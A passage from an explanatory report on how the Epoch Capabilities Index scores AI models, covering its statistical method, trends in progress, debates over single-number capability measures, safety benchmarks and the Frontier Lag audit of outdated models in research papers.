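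Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one best value. A computer repeatedly proposes a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and calculates how probable the real scores would be if that set were correct. It returns more often to the more plausible sets. The standard run ends with 4,000 sets. A model's published score is its average over those sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The fit uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power, so it does not assume the rise in scores over the years.

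Scores are noisy, and some benchmarks are noisier than others, so Epoch estimates a noise level s for each benchmark when fitting the model. It sets the standard deviation, the typical size of an error, at 2s√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the expected score. If s is 0.1, the typical error is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Scores near the ends of the range have less room to vary, and they also provide less information about a model's capability.

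For that reason, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after all benchmarks are adjusted to a scale from 0 to 1. Expected scores fall in that range on ARC-AGI for models between about 135 and 156 on the index, and on WeirdML for models between about 118 and 173. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, probably scores above 0.9 on both, so Epoch needs at least four harder benchmarks to place such a model on the index. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, even those close to 0 or 1.

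Finally, Epoch converts the raw capabilities to more convenient numbers by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

index score = 130 + 20 × (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

In this formula, c is the model's raw capability, c₁ is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and c₂ is GPT-5's. Epoch makes the conversion separately for each of the 4,000 sets, so the two anchors have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors. GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, has an interval about 2 points wide. The interval is more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, and 39 points wide for one weak model from 2023.

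The anchors also make the newest scores depend on old data. If better evidence widened the estimated raw gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%, and nothing else changed, a model at 174 would fall to about 172 even though its test results stayed the same.

I would not conclude from wide intervals alone that the lead of 174 over 169 is unreliable.

If the intervals for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are as wide as Claude Fable 5's, they overlap slightly. But the two models share part of that uncertainty, because anything that stretches the scale above GPT-5 moves both scores together. A proper check would count how many of the 4,000 sets put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead. Some records are clearly set by margins too small to show which model is better. For example, Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in a table that Epoch AI published with an analysis of the trend.

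Since 2025, Epoch has changed which scores it uses as well as its fitting method. Ho and colleagues required scores on at least four benchmarks but didn't require them to be between 0.1 and 0.9, and Epoch's FAQ still gives that simpler rule. Aigazine, a news site, reported that the index now takes each model's best result across all settings. Epoch's tables are consistent with this, since an older one lists GPT-5 separately at medium and high effort and a newer one lists it once. In the older table, GPT-5 did better at high effort than at medium on both mathematics tests shown, but its index score was slightly lower (149.6 against 150).

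Scores for unchanged models have moved too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 142.5 at the higher of two settings in the older table to 146.9 in the newer one, and OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.3 to 147.1. Epoch warns that scores may shift slightly whenever it adds data, but shifts this large probably also come from the change of method. These shifts are nearly as large as Claude Fable 5.2's lead, so a rater should compare scores only within one table and record its date.

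### The pace of progress

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Their values for the two models that later became anchors imply that one unit equals about 24 points on today's index, so the yearly improvement was roughly 13 points. Epoch's newer analysis puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

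| Record-setting model | Released | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

If scores had risen from GPT-5's at 14 points a year, they would have reached about 168 by 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That model scored 174, about six points higher, a level the trend would have reached about five months later. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly the same later that month, which makes a fluke in one company's results less likely, but two models are still weak evidence of a new trend.

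Ho and colleagues also compared the capability scores with a more concrete measure, the time horizon, which is estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year would mean nearly three doublings a year. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a rule of thumb from 2025 may not hold for models twenty points stronger.

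Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast developers are learning to get the same capability from less training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They assumed that capability depends on compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The estimate of k comes from families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. Across these families, k averaged 0.168. Among the best models from all companies, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

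This estimate is much less certain than the trend in scores. It depends on only three families of four models each. Two families imply yearly gains of four or five times, and the third implies about twenty. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third family but had no strong reason to exclude it, and they give an overall range of 1 to 50 times, where 1 would mean no gain. They also assumed that better methods help small and large models equally, which they lacked the data to test. "About six times a year" is a reasonable central guess, but anyone who bases a rating or forecast on it should also calculate the result with a figure of two or three.

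### Detecting an acceleration

Some researchers expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do most AI research. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method would give early warning of this. They generated artificial data in which capabilities suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast, and added noise. They then fitted two straight lines to the best models, using software to find the point where the lines meet. They counted a detection if the second line was steep enough compared with the first. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

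The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If one period in ten contained an acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. In a shorter account for general readers, Epoch AI mentions the quick detection but not the false alarms.

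On real scores, the method showed a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the detection threshold of 2. Epoch AI later estimated a 90% acceleration, also in April 2024, and a smaller one of 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

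Together these results make a real acceleration in 2024 likely, but the index and the other measures share some weaknesses because they all depend on tests designed for the models of the time. Epoch attributes the acceleration mostly to reasoning models. Its estimated start is about five months before the first reasoning model appeared, but that date is rough because only a few record-setting models came out around then.

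### Who uses the index

Epoch AI has used the index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed models. At 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months. The measured lag can be shorter because record scores rise in jumps, and the first closed model to pass a given score often exceeded it by several points. Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the real gap is larger.

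Commentators and forecasters use the index as a summary of the whole field. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses it to look for signs of faster progress, but had to rely on outsiders' estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos because Epoch had not released a score. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* pays out according to the top score Epoch reports by the end of the year. Its rules allow for an adjustment if Epoch changes the meaning of the scores, a precaution that more users of the index could copy. Researchers have also used the index to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are.

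Anthropic is probably the index's most important user, and it calculates its own version. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that the company did this in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, using both internal and external benchmarks. Anthropic uses the results to check whether its models are improving faster than before, which could mean that AI is speeding up its research. For Claude Opus 4.7, the company fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier models, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error, and Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

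Anthropic also uses the index in the debate about slowing AI development. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with charts of both loss and index scores over time. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

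The scores support this objection. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists several models with Anthropic's index scores. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The table compares these scores with Epoch's for the same models.

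| Model | Anthropic's version | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | about 129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | 133 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 141.8 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 |

The two versions' scores for each model compared are within about two points of each other, which is reassuring about the method because the versions use different sets of benchmarks. But Anthropic's score is higher for some models and lower for others, so the gap between two models can differ by more than two points. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points on Anthropic's version and 18 on Epoch's. The models compared are also older ones that many people have tested on public benchmarks. The two versions could differ more for new models, and outsiders cannot check a score that depends on private tests. A rater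 should never put Anthropic's scores and Epoch's in the same ranking.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models on Kaplan's charts, the latest from November 2026 and well above Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's public record of 174 therefore understates what the leading companies have, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large the gap is on Epoch's scale.

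Even a good capability score does not settle what to do about a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up, and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, but disputes one about AI doing AI research. The weak point is what Kane calls the decision inference, and a more precise index would strengthen it only if the company said beforehand which score would change its decision.

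### Funding and stated limits

Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models appear in the rankings, funded the work by Ho and colleagues, and two of the five authors worked there. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses this and describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch has full rights. The code is public, so anyone can rerun the calculation and check whether it favours Google. The choice of benchmarks is harder to audit because there is no neutral list to compare it with. Epoch says it looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The index had 41 benchmarks in June 2026.

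The index inherits the faults of those tests. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. It also included GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified, which contain the faulty questions described earlier. The formula assumes that a strong enough model can reach 100%, so it treats marks lost to faulty questions as a lack of capability. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

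Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch counters this by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores good or bad. This reduces the problem, but selective reporting can still skew a model's rating, especially when the model is new and has few results.

Epoch compares the index to an IQ test and says that a score means nothing by itself. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch chose 130 and 150 as the anchors for convenience. A highly specialised model may score low and still be excellent in its own field, which is one reason Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

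The top score also doesn't mean that a model can do a person's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

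## Whether one number can stand for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score. That makes sense only if performance on different tasks rises and falls together, so that a model with better results in mathematics is usually better at coding and science questions too. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives a formal version of this assumption, which in simplified form is:

result on a question = λg + ε

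Here g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the question depends on that ability, and ε is noise that affects only this question. If the formula is right, g explains all the agreement between tests. At the opposite extreme, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and a model's mathematics score does not help predict its coding score.

The assumption that one number can stand for capability can fail in several ways. A task may need two skills at once. In Jo and Wilson's example, a pupil who is brilliant at addition but can't subtract will probably get 3 + 4 − 1 wrong. Scores may also rise together for some reason other than a common ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, the taller ones know more words, but only because they are older. Even if the numbers put models in the right order, the distances between those numbers may be wrong. And some qualities that raters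 care about, such as safety, may not rise with capability.

### How closely benchmarks agree

The main argument for a single score is that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means they put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

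Other researchers have found much the same. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Measures from different makers also rank models similarly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with other measures across 20 models. The index's rank correlation with GPQA Diamond scores was 0.97, and its lowest was 0.75, with Arena ratings.

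For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves instead of relying on incomplete scores from other sources. Model rankings on a reasoning test agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as with rankings on other reasoning tests. A rating with separate marks for "reasoning" and "knowledge" would therefore look more detailed than a single score but tell the reader little more.

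This is good evidence for using one number to sort models roughly. A company with 50 models to choose from could reasonably use an index to discard the bottom 30. But some of the agreement comes from age, as with the children's vocabulary. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Age probably doesn't explain all of it, because Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

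### Two tests of the economic benchmarks

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu used the 96 entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks as of 6 July 2026. A model can have several entries because Artificial Analysis tests it at different levels of effort. Four of the twelve are economic benchmarks, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which a model uses a computer's command line to complete tasks.

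In the structural test, Zhu looked for groups of benchmarks that vary together. Each of the 12 benchmarks was rescaled to a variance of 1, making the total variance 12. The strongest shared pattern accounted for 9.53 of that, or 79%, while random data of the same size would rarely give more than 1.79. The next pattern accounted for only 0.91, less than the 1.57 that chance alone could produce. Counting only patterns stronger than chance could produce, the benchmarks have one dimension.

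Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Zhu then removed the effect of date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. With three factors, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The economic benchmarks still did not form a separate group under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

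In the predictive test, by contrast, three factors did better than a single average. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of those eleven scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, and it was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks. The average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but these methods were less accurate overall.

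The two tests disagree mainly because the structural one is harder to pass. With only 96 entries, a pattern has to stand out from chance to count as a dimension, but a fainter pattern can still improve predictions. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. So an average score seems to miss something about benchmarks of every kind, and there is little sign that economic tasks are special. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would have better tested whether they contain anything new.

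For someone using an index, the size of the errors matters more than the number of dimensions. Predictions from the average were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations, and those from three factors by 0.43. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, an error of 0.47 is about 7 points. Two models with the same average could easily be 10 points apart on that benchmark, enough to change which one a buyer chooses. Zhu concludes that leaderboards should report the benchmarks separately as well as the index. A ranking that mixes old and new models largely shows which ones are newer, so comparisons are more useful to buyers when the models are about the same age.

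### Claude models and human test-takers

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a search for a second dimension in the data behind the index. The analyst kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The main component captured about half of the variance, compared with 79% in Zhu's data, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include video questions and a factory-building game.

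Models score high on the second component if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst identified this profile as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. The component was barely larger than random data would produce, so the evidence for it is mostly that the pattern makes sense.

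Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main dimension. One is that models may have a single underlying ability, so anything that improves it makes a model better at everything. The other is that many unrelated abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

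The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. If there is one underlying ability, a high index score is evidence that a model will do well on them, but if developers have to improve each ability separately, a model with a high score may still be poor at anything they did not work on.

A single scale works even worse when it includes people. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, but a skilled generalist scores about 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% that guessing would give. Many models do well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on ARC-AGI. Epoch's formula can't reproduce both results because it predicts that whoever is ahead on one benchmark will be ahead on all of them.

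Researchers who added nine levels of human ability to Epoch's method used four dimensions instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles. The four-dimension version predicted held-back scores much better than a single scale did. However, the average test-taker had only about six scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of dimensions. The researchers had to add assumptions to prevent this, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some human groups differently.

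People and models clearly have different profiles, but the count of four dimensions partly reflects the researchers' choices. Zhu cites other researchers who counted three dimensions in one set of scores and eight in another, and notes that the count depends on the counting rule as well as the data.

### Ranks and distances

A scale can rank models reliably without reliably measuring how far apart they are. In Zhu's price study, removing six suspect benchmarks that link older models to newer ones hardly changed the ranking but cut one estimate of the yearly fall in AI prices by almost half.

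An invented example shows how this can happen. Two capability scales rate the same three models:

| Model | On sale from | Price | Capability on scale 1 | Capability on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | January | $1 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | January | $4 | 20 | 20 |
| Z | July | $4 | 30 | 30 |

Both scales put Z first, Y second and X third, and they differ only in how far X is behind Y. On scale 1, ten more points of capability quadrupled the price in January, so a model as good as Z would have cost $16 at January's prices. Z costs $4, so the price at constant quality has fallen by 75%. On scale 2, it took 20 points to quadruple the price, so ten points only doubled it. A model as good as Z would have cost $8, so the price has fallen by 50%.

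Something similar happened in Zhu's data. With all the linking benchmarks, a model that was one standard deviation more capable typically cost about 2.7 times as much. Without the six suspect ones, it cost about 1.6 times as much. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations either way, but without the six benchmarks that rise counted for only about half as much in the calculation.

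Tracking each model's own price gives a decline of about 7% a year. In every version of the calculation, the central estimate was at least four times that rate. It is therefore more certain that prices are falling than how fast they are falling.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the distances between models on an index depend on the curve its makers choose to relate capability to benchmark scores. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark. On the logistic curve that Epoch uses, the second improvement is 95% as large as the first. On a curve based on the normal distribution, another standard choice, it is 75% as large.

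Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, and worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. This assumption could be wrong, because new benchmarks may cover a wider or narrower range of ability than old ones. Without it, Epoch could not tell a change in the benchmarks from a change in the models.

Measures that rank models in much the same order can give very different pictures of progress. The Epoch index has risen fairly steadily, while METR's time horizons have grown very fast. Lewis points out that if each extra hour represented the same gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. Hours are a unit that readers can understand, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch gives up such a unit so that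 it can combine many benchmarks.

Two scales can also agree on a rate. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how quickly progress at the frontier erodes demand for existing models. Replacing its own capability measure with Epoch's, which uses a different set of benchmarks, changed the estimate by only about 3%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of outdated models in academic research, had more mixed results. It rechecked three findings from Epoch's index on two other scales. Two held on both, and the third on only one. Repeating a calculation on a second index takes little work, so anyone who publishes a rate should do it.

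These problems affect small gaps more than long trends, which are a main reason Epoch AI combines benchmarks. The index rose from about 129 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026, and no reasonable choice of curve or benchmarks would turn that into a decline. But a different set of benchmarks could easily reverse a lead of one or two points. For the same reason, giving a higher grade for every ten points on an index is harder to defend than grading by broad position in the ranking.

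### Errors that do not average out

Averaging benchmarks reduces random error. If twelve benchmarks each have an independent error of 6 points, their average has an error of only about 1.7 points. But averaging does not remove errors the benchmarks share, and two large reviews suggest many benchmarks have similar weaknesses.

For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, selected from 46,114 conference papers. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that were easy to obtain.

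The reviewers give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model may do well on it and still fail with larger numbers. If several benchmarks include questions from such exams, averaging their scores will not reveal the weakness. The review's percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review also covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

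The grading method can also create an error shared across benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by an AI model tend to produce similar rankings of models, even when the benchmarks were designed to measure different things.

Saturation is the other common weakness. Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of their 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, including 14 in the highest band. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That difference could be chance, although age and number of questions were the two most consistent predictors when they analysed all the factors together. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

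When many benchmarks are saturated, the order of the leading models in a general ranking depends on the few benchmarks on which their scores still differ. If those benchmarks mostly test mathematics and coding, the order mostly reflects skill in those two areas.

Zhu found that scores were least precise for the weakest models, having expected saturation to make them least precise for the strongest. The typical error was 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 for the strongest fifth, because developers and leaderboards test strong models on more benchmarks. Epoch's intervals, which are measured from its two anchor models, follow a different pattern. Testing a model on more benchmarks makes its score more precise but doesn't correct a fault that the benchmarks share.

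### Why safety needs several scores

The case for one number is much weaker for safety. Desai and colleagues sorted 39 safety benchmarks into seven groups by what each is supposed to measure. In the groups for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, two benchmarks from the same group often ranked models in unrelated or opposite orders.

Some safety goals also conflict. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Models that do better on the first kind tend to do worse on the second. Averaging the two scores hides this tradeoff. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both average 50, because each scores 100 on one benchmark and 0 on the other.

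*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for 134 models. Two factors explained 69% of the variation in their safety scores but fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. A model's strictness about refusing was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with a second factor that included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

Some safety benchmarks may really measure capability. In a typical question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ followed their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only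 bias score that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a rater who adds it to a safety grade may be crediting the model's reasoning twice.

What counts as safe can depend on the task and the user, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A hospital, unlike a toy maker, may want a model that discusses drug overdoses in detail. Raters can allow for this by publishing each safety result separately and setting a minimum for each.

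## How old the evidence is by the time it is used

A benchmark score describes one model on one date. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so an accurate result can mislead a rater a year later. Academic papers are especially likely to be out of date, because developers keep releasing new models while researchers choose one, run the tests, write up the results and wait for reviewers.

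### The Frontier Lag audit

David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured this delay in *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, later revised), an audit of academic papers that test AI. They pre-registered the audit by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before publication. In OpenAlex, a database of research, they found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model and gave a numerical result. The audit concentrates on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

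For 12,668 of these papers, the researchers could calculate a gap on Epoch's index:

gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

Only 18.4% of the papers that could be read in full give a test date. For the rest, the assumed test date is 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Suppose a paper from December 2025 tests only GPT-4o, which scores about 129. Its assumed test date is in June 2025, when the best available model scored about 147, so the gap is 18 points. If the tests took place just before publication, the gap is 24 points, because Gemini 3 Pro had come out in November with a score of 153.

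The table gives the audit's six hypotheses as questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How far behind the best available model are the models in papers? | 10.45 points (median) |
| Is the gap growing? | Yes, by 4.07 points a year |
| If the same family had a stronger model of about the same age, how much stronger was it? | 12.63 points (median of 4,014 papers) |
| How many abstracts about reasoning models say whether reasoning was on? | 2.2% (21.2% of full texts) |
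| How many papers combine an old model, poorly reported or weak elicitation, and a general claim about AI with no human comparison? | 8.9%, in fields where a human comparison was expected |
| Do papers with negative conclusions test older models? | No clear difference |

By the audit's estimate, the best models improved by 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. On Arena's scale the median gap is 94 points, so visitors would prefer the best available model in about 63% of comparisons. The last result in the table suggests that researchers who find AI disappointing have not tested especially old models.

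The evidence that the gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. In the 746 papers that state a usable test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Many other papers say only that they tested "ChatGPT", which the researchers took to mean GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model from 2023. They checked 189 of these papers whose full text names the version, and found that their assumption had made the gap too large in 119 and too small in none. If every such paper had used the best model then available in ChatGPT, the overall median would fall to 2.21 points. The gap grew from year to year under both assumptions.

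The third result is weaker still. It compares models released within 90 days of each other and counts only papers for which a stronger related model existed, so it could not have been negative. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI gives a release date for GPT-4 that is one day earlier, and using that date lowers the median from 12.63 to 8.54.

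Two people who coded a sample of papers for the audit agreed only 72% of the time on which model a paper mainly tested. Under the pre-registered plan, work should have stopped until they had revised and rechecked the coding, but it continued. The revised paper's abstract gives a gap of 10.85 points, growing by 5.53 a year, but these figures seem to come from an earlier version, so anyone who cites the audit should take the numbers from its results.

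### From one old model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the model tested. The estimate depends somewhat on judgement, since one coder's labels give 50.2% and the other's give 58.6%. The odds of an abstract making such a general claim rose by 23% a year, which would raise a share of 50% to about 55% after one year.

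In one invented example, a paper tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on descriptions of patients, without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. Its abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads only the abstract may reasonably conclude that no current model can help. General claims are sometimes justified, since a study of ten leading models can support a broader conclusion than a study of one old model, but the audit's coding treats the two alike.

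Gringras and Salahshoor also doubt Epoch's index as a yardstick, calling it the "least-bad option". The index tends to underrate specialised models, but this probably matters little here because almost none of the papers' main models were specialised. More seriously, Epoch did not rerun all the older models with as much effort as newer ones, which could make the older ones look weaker than they are. Gringras and Salahshoor had also planned to compare models on the benchmarks closest to each paper's task, but did not report the results. A gap of ten points on a general index is therefore weak evidence of how much worse an older model is at, for example, summarising a contract.

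The audit also does not show that any paper reached the wrong conclusion. Someone would have to repeat the experiments with newer models to find out.

### How syntheses add to the delay

In the audit, the median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. Peer review may not explain all of that difference, since the two groups also cover different subjects. An evidence synthesis that favours peer-reviewed work will still tend to rely on older evidence, and producing the synthesis adds further delay.

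Suppose researchers test a model in January and a journal publishes the paper in October. A synthesis with a December evidence cut-off includes the paper and comes out in February, and a rater consults the synthesis the following December. The result is then 23 months old, and at 14 points a year the best models have gained about 27 points since the test. Interim updates, such as those to the International AI Safety Report, shorten the delay between the synthesis and the rating but not the delay between the test and the paper's publication.

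Preferring stronger study designs can also make the evidence older. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. Over that period, the typical age of the newest model named in a study, measured when the study came out, rose from about four months to about 18 months. Randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, tested models typically 14 months older than those in other studies. In 62% of the trials, the model belonged to a family its developer had discontinued.

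### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* a best score of 8.0% on the full set, by OpenAI's o1. The Stanford AI Index, published in April 2026, put the best score at 38.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

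The rise is real, but the three scores are not strictly comparable because Claude Fable 5.2 had tools. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about Anthropic's tests that shares its title with the paper, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. If tools helped Claude Fable 5.2 by the same eight points, it would have scored about 66% without them.

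The first score was also low partly because the organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. A model of the same ability that was not used in that selection would probably have scored somewhat higher. Contamination could have raised the later scores, because the questions have been public since early 2025. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model look for copied answers, but neither step can remove what a model learned in training.

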